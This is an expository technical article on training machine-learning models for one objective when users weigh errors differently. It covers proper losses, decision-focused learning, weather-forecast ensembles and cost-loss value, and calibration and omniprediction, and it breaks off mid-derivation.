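# Training on one objective and serving many users

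## One training objective and many users

Machine learning fits a computer model to data so that the model can predict outcomes or choose actions in new cases. Developers nearly always pick one number that measures how well the model does, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model until that number stops improving. The people who later use the model rarely have a say in this choice, and they would often disagree about which number to use. For example, a hospital may give the same risk score to its doctors and its accountants, and a chatbot company serves the same model to lawyers and schoolchildren.

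### Loss, reward and the single number

In prediction, the training data consist of $n$ past cases. Each case $i$ has a description $x_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, and a model $h$ turns the description into a prediction $h(x_i)$. A loss $\ell(h(x_i), y_i)$ measures how bad the prediction was, given the outcome. By the usual convention, which *Empirical Risk Minimization with $f$-Divergence Regularization* (2026) follows, the loss is never negative and equals zero when the prediction matches the outcome.

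What a developer would like to make small is the risk, $R(h) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x),y)]$, the average loss over the whole population of future cases. Nobody has that population, only a sample from it. The standard substitute is the average over the sample, and choosing the model that makes it smallest is empirical risk minimisation:

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

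Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models under consideration, such as all neural networks of a certain shape. The average does not show how the losses are distributed among people. A model with losses of 1, 1 and 1 on three patients has the same average loss as one with losses of 0, 0 and 3.

Robots, game players and chatbots act as well as predict, and for them developers use a reward, a number that is high when things go well. A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the agent's action in each situation, or a probability for each possible action. Reward maximisation means choosing the policy with the highest expected total:

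$$\pi^{\star} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $r$ the reward. For a language model the situation is the conversation so far, the action is an answer, and the policy is the model's distribution of answers. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. A loss is a reward with the sign flipped, so most of what holds for one holds for the other.

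Training uses a single number because an optimiser has to determine which of any two models is better, and two numbers per model don't always determine that. *Toward a theory of multi-objective learning* (So, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that should be both safe and quick. If one model commits two safety violations and takes 30 minutes, and another commits four and takes 25, neither is better on both counts. A model is Pareto optimal if it can improve on one count only by getting worse on another, and there is usually a curve of such models. Training by small adjustments has the same problem, because a step that lowers one loss may raise the other. Somebody has to combine the losses into one, and how they combine them determines the point on the curve.

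Ordinary training weights the classes without anyone choosing the weights. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) splits a classifier's usual average loss by true class, and the weight on each class is its share of the examples in the batch. A disease that makes up 1% of the examples gets 1% of the weight, no matter how harmful it is to miss.

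De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, draw on fifteen years of applied work in government and public policy. They argue that almost every institutional problem has several objectives, because resources are limited and the people served value different things, but the algorithm still optimises one scalar loss. They make an exception for offline benchmarks with no resource limit and one homogeneous stakeholder, a setting that resembles academic competitions but few hospitals.

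### One risk score, three users

*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) starts with a hospital that predicts the probability of an adverse event from a patient's health records. An intensive-care doctor, a discharge planner and an actuary all want to use the prediction. The paper's opening examples of events range from death within 12 hours to a cardiovascular event within ten years, but its mathematics uses the same outcome for every user. *Multi-objective Learning* (Haghtalab, 2026), a talk on the same work, uses a cardiac event within 24 hours as that outcome, and this version is easier to reason about.

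The three users differ first in how much different errors matter to them. The doctor must act quickly and may care mostly about whether a yes or no was right. The zero-one loss measures this, with 1 for a wrong call and 0 for a right one. The actuary needs an accurate probability and may use the square loss, $(q-y)^2$ for a reported probability $q$. If a patient's true risk is 20% and a model reports 45%, the doctor's decision doesn't change, since both figures lead to "no", but the actuary would set aside more than twice the right amount.

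They also use the model on different cases. The doctor's patients are in intensive care, the planner's are nearly ready to go home, and the actuary's may be in one age band that overlaps both groups. A blood pressure that is normal for the first group could be a warning in the second, and a model fitted mostly to one group may perform poorly on the other.

Users also differ in the output they want. Suppose the hospital has a language model write a note to go with each score. The doctor wants one line, the planner wants something a family can follow, and the actuary wants billing codes. The hospital can check the 20% forecasts against what happens to many patients, but it can't check how long the note should have been that way. Users with different costs and cases still have a common fact to predict, but users who want different outputs may not, so a better probability can't fully resolve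 those differences.

### The probability that would serve everyone, and why nobody has it

For users who do need a probability, there is an ideal model. The Bayes predictor is the true probability of the outcome given everything observed about the case, $p^{\star}(x) = \Pr[y=1 \mid x]$. Each user turns it into an action by post-processing, which takes the finished probability $p$ and a loss and needs no further data:

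$$k_\ell(p) = \arg\min_{a} \; \big[\, p\,\ell(a,1) + (1-p)\,\ell(a,0) \,\big].$$

The bracket is the expected loss of action $a$. With $p = 0.2$, "yes" has an expected loss of 0.8 for the doctor and "no" has 0.2, so the doctor answers "no". Suppose the planner assigns a loss of 9 to sending home a patient who then has a cardiac event, and 1 to keeping a patient who would have been fine. Sending the patient home then has an expected loss of $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$ and keeping the patient has $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, so the planner keeps the patient. The actuary, under the square loss, reports 0.2.

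One number supports three different actions because the expected loss of any action in a given case depends on the case only through $p^{\star}(x)$. Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss in each case also minimizes the total over any group of cases, so no other model working from the same records can do better for any of these users on any set of patients. This requires that the loss depend only on the action and the outcome, and that the outcome be the one the user cares about. A 24-hour probability is of little use to an actuary interested in the next ten years.

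Training can aim at true probabilities only if the loss favours them. A proper loss is one whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. The square loss qualifies. If the truth is $p$ and the report is $q$, its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. The absolute loss $|q-y|$ does not qualify. At a true risk of 20%, reporting 0.2 costs 0.32 on average and reporting 0 costs only 0.2, so a model trained on it will drift towards flat yeses and noes. Balakrishnan and colleagues use a neat fact that ties the two ideas together: if a user post-processes a forecast for any loss at all, the loss that results is proper as a function of the forecast, because acting on a wrong probability can never do better on average than acting on the right one.

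With unlimited data and an unrestricted set of models, minimising the square loss would yield the Bayes predictor. Finite data remove this guarantee. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a quantitative version of the no-free-lunch theorem. If there are twice as many possible cases as records in the sample, then for every learning algorithm there is a perfectly predictable rule on which, with probability at least one in ten, the algorithm errs on at least a tenth of cases. At least half the cases never appear in the sample, and if coin tosses set their labels, any algorithm would get half of those wrong on average. That is at least a quarter of all cases, so some particular labelling must produce an average error at least that high.

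This is a worst case, and real patients do not vary as randomly as coin tosses. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states the conclusion more carefully, arguing that every algorithm that works from data alone has a built-in bias towards some kinds of situation, which prevents it from learning others that a different algorithm could have learned. No algorithm is best in every situation, although some are better than others.

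A result on individual probabilities applies more directly to the hospital. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) asks how narrow a confidence interval for one person's true probability can be if it must stay valid whatever the data look like. If every patient's true risk is exactly 50%, Barber's formula shows that a 90% interval must have an average length of at least 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, however many records there are. This is because, when no two patients have identical records, the data cannot distinguish a world where every patient has a 50% risk from one where some fine detail of the record already determines each patient's outcome.

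The result weakens when cases repeat. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) puts the boundary at a sample size of roughly the square root of the number of distinct kinds of case. For a million equally common kinds of patient, that is about a thousand records. But forty yes-or-no entries allow about a trillion different records, and the square root of a trillion is a million. A real health record has far more than forty entries.

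Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, call learning the Bayes predictor impossible in general, because of limits on both data and computation. One can either assume something about the world, for instance that similar patients have similar risks, and accept that the guarantee fails if the assumption does, or seek a weaker guarantee. The paper takes the second approach and asks for a predictor that, after post-processing, does nearly as well as the best member of a chosen benchmark class of simpler models. The panprediction guarantee extends this to groups of cases.

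### Four responses and what each costs

Training a separate model for each user would fit every user's loss and cases, but the main drawback is the amount of data required. Haghtalab estimates that separate models for $k$ groups need about $k$ times as much data as a model for one group, and small groups make the problem worse. If a decent model takes 10,000 records and the actuary's patients are 2% of admissions, the hospital needs 500,000 admissions to train the actuary's model. Users who differ only in their loss require less data, since Gopalan and colleagues note that several learning algorithms can run on the same data. Even then, the losses have to be known at training time, and a treatment invented next year will bring risks and benefits that no one wrote down. Separate models are impractical for a chatbot's users because there are so many of them. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026)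 reports that the company, which makes ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users in total.

Averaging the users' risks into one objective, $\min_h \sum_k w_k R_k(h)$, needs one training run. If the users share a loss, the record shows which group a patient belongs to, and the model is flexible enough to treat the groups differently, then the best answer for each case is also the best for the average, and no user is worse off. When the model has to compromise, the weights $w_k$ determine which users get worse results. Haghtalab points out that a model with 5% error overall can have 50% error on a tenth of the population. If the losses are in different units, such as minutes of travel and safety violations, the weights also set how many minutes count as much as one violation, and someone has to justify that choice.

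A developer who worries about that neglected tenth can minimise the largest risk instead, $\min_h \max_k R_k(h)$. In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) show that the worst risk over the training groups is also the worst over every possible mixture of them, so a change in the mix of patients from those groups cannot push the risk any higher. They also show how the method can go wrong, which a small calculation illustrates. Suppose a model predicts length of stay in two wards with a single number $c$, under square loss. Stays in the first ward average 4 days with a variance of 25, and stays in the second average 8 days with a variance of 1. The risks are $(c-4)^2 + 25$ and $(c-8)^2 + 1$. The first is larger at $c=4$, and any move away from 4 raises it, so minimising the largest risk gives $c=4$. The second ward then has a risk of 17 when it could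 have had 1, because stays in the first ward are inherently hard to predict. Subtracting each ward's lowest achievable risk before minimising the maximum gives $c=6$, which leaves each ward's risk 4 above its lowest.

Finding the worst-case solution in practice is also difficult. In a simulation with three groups, Freni and colleagues measured how far several methods landed from the exact worst-case answer. An ordinary random forest (an average of many decision trees) had an error of 6.97 and their worst-case forest 2.25, but a neural network built for the same worst-case goal had an error of 11.88, larger than that of the ordinary forest, which ignored the goal. According to Haghtalab, the approach needs as much data as many specialised models would when datasets are a fixed size. It saves data when the learner can request more cases from whichever group it is performing badly on, which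 a hospital cannot do with heart patients.

The last response is to train one model and adapt it once the user's purpose is clear. The adaptation can be as light as post-processing a probability or writing instructions into a language model's prompt, or as heavy as further training on the user's own examples. It works only if the first training run left in the model what later users need, and an example from So shows how easily that condition fails. Coin 1 is either fair or leans slightly to heads, and coin 2 is either fair or leans slightly to tails. Either way, "heads" is a best guess for the first and "tails" for the second. Now a new user needs one guess to cover both coins. The right guess depends on which coin leans more, which can be worked out from stored probabilities but not from the two stored guesses. So's theorems show that under the zero-one loss, knowing the best model for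 every single task does not reduce the data needed to learn the trade-offs, whereas under the square or logistic loss, which are both proper, it greatly reduces the labelled data needed.

Adaptation also requires users to know their own costs or describe what they want. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) distinguishes the user's risk on their own task from the objectives the system optimises, and nothing in its set-up makes the two agree. The user in its analysis acts by choosing the context, the text that precedes the answer. De Unánue and Sobrino accept that large pretrained models transfer general features such as syntax and visual patterns, but they say a model fine-tuned for one organisation will not work in another unless people rebuild the whole pipeline around it, from the data to the local definition of success. Their evidence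 comes from public-sector decision support, where such definitions vary a lot between offices, and it bears less on a user who only wants a shorter answer.

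## Users for whom errors cost different amounts

Two users may want to predict the same quantity for the same people and differ only in how bad they consider each kind of error. A model trained for the first user can be nearly useless to the second, even after post-processing, because training on one loss may discard information the second user needs for their decision.

### Mean against median

Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which the outcome $y$ is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.8 to 1. The user has to choose one number, $t$. Under the square loss, the best choice is the mean, $0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$ (the paper mistakenly prints 0.45). Under the absolute loss, $|t-y|$, raising $t$ slightly reduces the loss if the outcome is above $t$ and increases it if the outcome is below, so the best choice is the median, which has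 half the probability on each side. The outcome 0 has probability 0.4, so the other 0.1 below the median comes from the upper range, where a probability of 0.6 is spread over a width of 0.2. The median is therefore $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1/0.6 \approx 0.83$.

The mean has a higher expected absolute loss than the median (0.432 against 0.377), and the median has a higher expected square loss than the mean (0.282 against 0.196). A user who has only the mean or only the median cannot work out the other. An outcome that always equals 0.54 has the same mean as the example but a median of 0.54, and changing the example's zero to 0.7 raises the mean to 0.82 but leaves the median at 0.83.

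*Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) describes a retailer who sells an item for \$1 and buys it at a wholesale price $c$ that changes daily. Stocking a little more is profitable as long as the chance of selling it exceeds $c$. If demand follows the distribution above, the best order is the median, 0.83, when $c$ is 0.5, and 0.9 when $c$ is 0.3. The retailer should order nothing when $c$ is above 0.6, because even the first unit sells only 60% of the time. The mean, 0.54, is not the single best order at any wholesale price, so a forecast of average demand is a poor guide to how much to order.

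The same paper studies how many numbers a forecast must contain to serve a family of losses. For the square losses, two are enough: the averages of $y$ and $y^2$. To estimate every absolute loss to within $\varepsilon$, the forecast needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ numbers, which is roughly a hundred for an accuracy of 0.001. For yes-or-no outcomes, one probability is enough because it describes the whole distribution.

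### When a risk is high enough to act

Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has a disease. Treating a healthy patient costs $c_{FP}$ (a false positive) and failing to treat a sick one costs $c_{FN}$ (a false negative). Treatment then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and no treatment has $p\,c_{FN}$, so treatment is better when

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

The risk threshold for treatment depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Suppose two doctors see a patient with a 20% risk. The first sets the cost of unnecessary treatment at 1 and of missed treatment at 9, the same values the hospital's discharge planner used, so the threshold is 10% and the patient should be treated. The second sets both costs at 1, so the threshold is 50% and the patient should not be treated. A yes-or-no classifier trained for equal costs outputs "no" for both doctors, which is wrong for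 the first doctor whenever a patient's risk is between 10% and 50%.

Post-processing can't recover the probabilities from the label. Suppose half of the patients labelled "no" have a 2% risk and half have a 20% risk. The first doctor can treat all of them, at an average loss of 0.89, or none of them, at 0.99. Given the probabilities, the same doctor would treat only the patients with a 20% risk and reduce the average loss to 0.49.

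The threshold rule assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome, which is often untrue outside weather forecasting. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) discusses the early-warning systems that American school districts use to find pupils who may not graduate. The districts want to change the outcome they predict. Suppose tutoring would raise one pupil's chance of graduating from 40% to 42% and another's from 70% to 90%. A threshold on risk picks the first pupil, although the second would gain ten times as much. A user in this situation needs the probability of the outcome under each possible decision, and Kim and Perdomo's method for learning these probabilities requires data in which decisions were assigned at random.

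### Why thresholding a fitted model can fail

Users who weigh errors differently can share one probability model, with each user applying their own threshold. A common choice is logistic regression, which adds up the features with fitted weights and converts the sum to a probability with an S-shaped curve. Every user gets the right decision if the fitted probabilities are the true ones. But the set of models being fitted may not include the true one, and then the probabilities can be wrong exactly where some user's threshold lies.

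Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0.1 and 1, and a true probability of

$$\Pr[y=1 \mid x] = \frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}.$$

A user with threshold $\tau$ should act when this fraction exceeds $\tau$, which rearranges to $x_2 < \frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\,x_1$. The boundary between acting and not acting is a line through the origin. Its slope is 1 when the two errors cost the same, 3 when a false negative costs three times as much as a false positive, and 1/3 when those costs are reversed. Some linear classifier is therefore exactly right for each user, but users with different cost ratios need different classifiers.

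Logistic regression has one set of weights, so changing the threshold shifts the boundary without turning it. If cases are spread evenly over the square, then by symmetry the fitted model scores every case by $x_1 - x_2$. A patient with features (0.1, 0.5) and another with (0.6, 1) both score −0.4, but their true risks are 17% and 37.5%. A doctor with a threshold of 25% should treat only the second, and no cut-off on the score separates them.

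Recalibrating the finished score doesn't help either. The standard methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, fit a curve that converts each score into a probability matching the observed frequency. Everyone with a score of −0.4 would get about 30%, which is the correct average for that score, and the doctor would treat both patients. The information that distinguishes them was in the features and can't be recovered from the single score.

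Choosing better features would solve this problem. The log-odds of the outcome equal $\log x_1 - \log x_2$, so logistic regression on the logarithms contains the true model, and its thresholds work for every user. A developer would have to know in advance to use logarithms, or use a model flexible enough to fit this relationship. Gopalan and colleagues cite results showing that, for certain accuracy measures such as the F-score, thresholding gives the best classifier obtainable by thresholding any model in the chosen family. But they doubt that the output of logistic regression can give reasonable guarantees for the square or exponential loss. They propose the omnipredictor, a probability estimate with a guarantee for a whole family of losses.

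### Training for the decision itself

Researchers in operations research, who study problems such as routing and stock control, often argue instead that if accurate predictions don't always lead to good decisions, a developer should train for good decisions. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) compares predict-then-optimise with decision-focused learning. In predict-then-optimise, a model first learns to estimate the unknown quantities, and an optimiser then uses the estimates to make a decision. In decision-focused learning, the training objective is the quality of the resulting decision.

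Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives a current statement of the case. Let $c$ be the true costs of the available options, $\hat c$ the predicted costs and $w^*(\hat c)$ the decision that looks cheapest under the prediction. The decision loss is

$$\ell_{\text{decision}}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c),$$

the extra cost of acting on the prediction when one could have acted on the truth. Suppose a driver can take a road that always costs 1 or a second road that today costs 0.9. A prediction of 0.5 for the second road is far off but leads to the right choice, so its decision loss is zero. A prediction of 1.05 is much closer, but it sends the driver down the wrong road at an extra cost of 0.1.

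Liu's own example also has two roads, and the cost of the uncertain one depends on a feature $x$ such as the weather. The relation is curved, but the model is a straight line. With the least-squares line, the driver switches roads at $x = 4$, although the right place to switch is near $x = 1$. A line that fits the data much worse overall puts the switch in the right place and produces nearly optimal decisions. A simple model has to be wrong somewhere, and training for the decision moves the errors to values of $x$ where they have little effect on the driver's choice.

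For this reason, decision-focused learning does best when the model class does not contain the true model. In the two-feature example, for instance, training a linear classifier directly on costs of 1 and 3 can find the line $x_2 = 3x_1$, which no threshold on the logistic score can reproduce. Liu explains that the advantage reverses when the class does contain the true model. Many different predictions lead to the same decision, so the decision loss discards much of the information in the data, and the model learns more slowly than one trained for accuracy.

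Training this way is also harder. A small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged and occasionally flips it, so the loss is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. The usual training method improves a model through small adjustments, but a flat loss gives no indication of which adjustments would help. Developers therefore substitute smoother losses. Many versions must also solve the user's optimisation problem repeatedly during training, which *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) treats as the main bottleneck. That paper still argues for the approach, on the grounds that the two-stage pipeline generally ignores constraints specific to the problem and the fact that some errors are worse than others.

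A more basic difficulty for a model with many users is that the decision loss Liu describes does not change when all the predicted costs are multiplied by the same positive number. If two roads cost 2 and 3, predictions of 4 and 6 are just as good for a driver choosing between them, but an accountant who used them to budget for fuel would set aside twice the right amount. Liu also recommends gathering data near the decision threshold, between 0 and 2 in the road example, where it most improves the choice. A user whose alternative road costs 3 might need data from somewhere else.

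Decision-focused learning is the better choice when one decision matters, its costs are known and stable at training time, the model is simple relative to the problem, and the optimisation takes little enough computation to repeat. A warehouse with a fixed routing problem may meet these conditions. A retailer whose wholesale price changes would need to retrain the model whenever the price moves, or predict enough of the demand distribution to cover every price.

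### Weather forecasts and the people who use them

Weather services issue one forecast to many users, and they have measured the effect of the training loss in detail. The first successful AI weather models minimised the mean squared error, so they learned to forecast an average of the possible futures. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, both equally likely, and the wind will be 30 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20 for both towns. An operator who has a bridge in each town and closes a bridge when the forecast reaches 25 would leave both open, although each has a 50% chance of dangerous wind.

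The *GenCast* paper (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2023) reports this smoothing in GraphCast, a leading AI model trained on squared error. GraphCast's forecasts grew blurrier at longer range, and it badly underestimated wind speed, partly because winds from opposite directions cancel in an average. The GenCast model, built at Google DeepMind, generates a sample of possible futures. It refines random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, then repeats the step until it reaches 15 days. Fifty runs with different noise give an ensemble of fifty forecasts, and the predicted probability of an event is the share of forecasts in which it occurs.

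The researchers compared GenCast with ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on weather from 2019. GenCast scored significantly better on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast range. They also made an ensemble from GraphCast by starting it from slightly different conditions. That version beat ENS on only 27% of the combinations and was consistently overconfident, so varying the inputs did not restore the range of outcomes that squared-error training had smoothed away.

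To measure what a forecast is worth to a particular user, meteorologists use a cost-loss model. Protection costs $C$ whether or not the bad weather comes, and an unprotected user loses $L$ if it does. A needless precaution then costs $C$, and a missed one costs $L - C$ more than protecting would have, so the earlier threshold becomes $C/L$. With $N_{TP}$ correct warnings, $N_{FP}$ false alarms and $N_{FN}$ misses over $N$ occasions, *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of rainfall forecasts, computes the user's average expense as

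$$E = \frac{(N_{TP}+N_{FP})\,C + N_{FN}\,L}{N}.$$

Relative economic value measures a forecast's worth to a particular user on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing how common the event is and 1 means a perfect forecast. Suppose floods come on 10 days in 100, $L = 100$, and a yes-or-no forecast warns on 20 days, 8 of which have floods. A user with $C = 10$ pays an average of 4 a day in protection and flood losses with the forecast, 10 without it and 1 with a perfect forecast, for a value of $(10-4)/(10-1) \approx 0.67$. A user with $C = 50$ pays 12 with the forecast but only 10 by never protecting, for a value of −0.4. If the forecast gave a probability instead, the second user could protect on fewer days.

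Price and colleagues report such values for users facing extreme events. For heat above the 99.99th percentile, forecast one day ahead, GenCast had 1.9 times the value of ENS at a cost-loss ratio of 0.05. For tropical cyclones at a ratio of 0.01, GenCast's value was higher than that of ENS by 11% at one day ahead, 38% at three days and 106% at five.

*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that the models it tested had difficulty providing value at ratios below 0.01 for rain, wind speed and a measure of air pressure aloft. With fifty forecasts, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, so a user with a ratio of 0.01 has to act if even one forecast shows the event. Published values can also overstate how useful a forecast is. *MW-Nowcast* tries every available probability threshold for each user and reports the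 best result, which a user who chooses a threshold in advance may not achieve.

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the weather model Aardvark. The original issues one forecast, while the other has random variation added inside it and further training on a score for probabilistic forecasts, and issues an ensemble. For unusually high or low values one day ahead, the original had positive value only for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. By day ten the highest value for any user had fallen to 0.07 for the original and 0.32 for the ensemble. The ensemble's average also had errors 11% lower than the original forecast, so by that measure it was better for users who wanted one number too.

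Not every user benefited. For forecasts of strong winds at weather stations one day ahead, the original had value at ratios up to 0.28 and the ensemble only up to 0.25. The new system also remained well behind ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, although the gap narrowed at longer range.

ECMWF has made the same change in its daily operations. Its first operational AI model, which came out in February 2025, issues a single forecast. An AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July, and ECMWF (2025) explained that users gain much more from the full range of scenarios. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe how the developers replaced squared error with a proper score for whole distributions. Training produces two forecasts, $a$ and $b$, for each case, and in its basic form the score is

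$$\tfrac12|a-y| + \tfrac12|b-y| - \tfrac12|a-b|,$$

where lower is better and the last term offsets the penalty for disagreement between the two. In the storm example, forecasting 20 both times scores 10. Drawing each forecast at random from 10 and 30 scores 5 on average, so the realistic forecasts win. Under squared error a smoothed forecast would cost 100 and a random realistic one 200, and the order is reversed.

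Lang and Magnusson report that the AI ensemble improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25% for upper-air variables, which describe conditions above the surface, and also forecast temperature near the ground better. It did worse at the higher levels of the atmosphere and on wind speed near the ground. When Storm Hans brought as much as 446 millimetres of rain in a day to the southern Alps in April 2025, both ensembles underestimated the peak, the AI ensemble by more. Lang and Magnusson suggest that one likely reason is its coarser grid, about 30 kilometres against 9. A suitable training loss removes one cause of missed extremes but can't supply detail that the grid is too coarse to represent.

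The second version of ECMWF's AI ensemble has run since 12 May 2026. It produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each reaching 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *aifs ens 2.0*. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the accompanying single-forecast model now produces less smooth and more physically realistic weather, but that these improvements did not directly lead to better verification scores. NOAA, the American weather agency, still uses physics-based forecasts alongside AI. Its AI ensemble has 31 members and needs 9% of the computing power of the traditional one, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). In initial tests, a combined ensemble of 62 members consistently outperformed both the AI-only and the physics-only versions.

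## One probability estimate for many losses

Nobody knows the true probability, and an estimate can serve some users badly, as logistic regression did in the example with two features. The omnipredictor that Gopalan and colleagues proposed may also be wrong about many individual cases, provided that its errors don't mislead the people who act on it. Calibration is the simplest condition on these errors, but it isn't enough to ensure that.

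### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A predictor $p$ is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability $v$, a fraction $v$ have the outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v\,] = v \quad \text{for every } v.$$

Real predictors meet this condition only approximately. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a prediction and the frequency of the outcome among cases with that prediction:

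$$\mathrm{ECE}(p) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x)] - p(x)\,\big|.$$

A perfectly calibrated predictor can be useless. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a high level of a blood marker and a 35% risk of a cardiac event, while the other half have a low level and a 5% risk. A predictor that gives everyone 20% is calibrated, because 20% of all patients have the event. Suppose also that a doctor assigns a loss of 1 to an unnecessary treatment and 3 to a missed case, so the threshold for treatment is 25%. If the doctor relies on the predictor, nobody is treated and the average loss is $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$. Treating only the patients with a high marker level would reduce the average loss to 0.4.

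Multiaccuracy catches this failure. It takes a collection $\mathcal{G}$ of test functions, each of which gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, and requires that the prediction errors have almost no correlation with any of them:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,g(x)\,(y - p(x))\,]\,\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

If $g$ is 1 inside a group of patients and 0 outside it, passing the test means that the average prediction in the group is about right. The predictor that gives everyone 20% fails the test for patients with a high marker, where the expression equals $0.5 \times (0.35 - 0.20) = 0.075$.

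Multiaccuracy alone can also lead to bad decisions. A predictor could give a risk of 0 to high-marker patients with an even record number and 70% to those with an odd one. The group's average prediction would be correct, but the doctor would leave half of these patients untreated. Calibration rules out this predictor, since 35% of the patients with a predicted risk of 0 go on to have the event. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, study predictors that meet both conditions and call the combination calibrated multiaccuracy.

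Multicalibration, which comes from research on fairness between groups, is stronger still. It applies the test functions separately at each predicted value:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,g(x)\,(y - p(x)) \mid p(x)\,]\,\Big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

When the test functions indicate group membership, this requires calibration within every group. Suppose a ward has equal numbers of men and women, and a predictor assigns a risk of 20% to half of each sex and 40% to the other half. The true rates are as follows.

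| | Predicted 20% | Predicted 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 50% |
| Women | 30% | 30% |

Each column averages to its predicted value, so the predictor is calibrated. Each row averages 30%, which is also the average prediction for that sex, so the predictor is multiaccurate for men and women. But every entry differs from its prediction by ten points, so the predictor is not multicalibrated.

### The omniprediction guarantee

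Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a family of losses and $\mathcal{H}$ the benchmark class. A predictor $p$ is an omnipredictor, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if for every loss $\ell$ in $\mathcal{L}$

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),\, y)\,] \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}[\,\ell(h(x),\, y)\,] + \varepsilon,$$

where $k_\ell$ is the post-processing that turns a probability into the best action for the loss. The left side uses the same $p$ for every loss, while the benchmark model on the right can be a different one each time. In the earlier example with two features, users with different costs needed different lines, and Gopalan and colleagues report that an omnipredictor comes close to the lowest possible loss for all of them. Such a predictor usually can't belong to the benchmark class itself.

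The best benchmark models for different users can contradict one another. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) gives an example with one feature, $x$, that takes three values. A tenth of cases have $x = 0.05$ and a true probability of 30%, six tenths have $x = 0.45$ and a probability of 90%, and the rest have $x = 0.85$ and a probability of 40%. The benchmark models are straight lines, so each can only separate low values of $x$ from high ones. A user with a threshold of 35% should act on the middle and upper groups, and a rising line does that. A user with a threshold of 75% should act on the middle group alone, which no line can isolate. The best available line for this user also acts on the lowest group, which the first user's line leaves out, because that group is small and the mistake adds little to the user's loss.

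One line therefore puts the lowest group below 35%, and another puts it above 75%. No probability can be in both ranges, but an omnipredictor only has to do about as well as each line. Predicting 30% for this group leads to the same decision as the first line and a better one than the second.

### The proof by imaginary outcomes

The original proof of omniprediction works directly from multicalibration. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues found a more intuitive proof, which compares real outcomes with imaginary ones.

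Keep the same patients, but replace each real outcome $y$ with an imaginary outcome $\tilde y$ drawn from the predictor's own probability, so that $\tilde y = 1$ with probability $p(x)$. For these imaginary outcomes, $p$ is the Bayes predictor by construction. Post-processing it gives the best action in every case, and so for every loss and every benchmark model $h$

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),\, \tilde y)\,] \le \mathbb{E}[\,\ell(h(x),\, \tilde y)\,].$$

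This holds for any predictor at all, even a terrible one. To say something about real patients, the proof needs two further conditions. Decision outcome indistinguishability requires the user's own loss to be nearly the same on real and imaginary outcomes:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)), y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)), \tilde y)]\,\big| \le \beta.$$

Hypothesis outcome indistinguishability requires the same of each benchmark model:

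$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), \tilde y)]\,\big| \le \gamma.$$

The guarantee then follows in three steps, from real outcomes to imaginary ones and back:

$$\begin{aligned}
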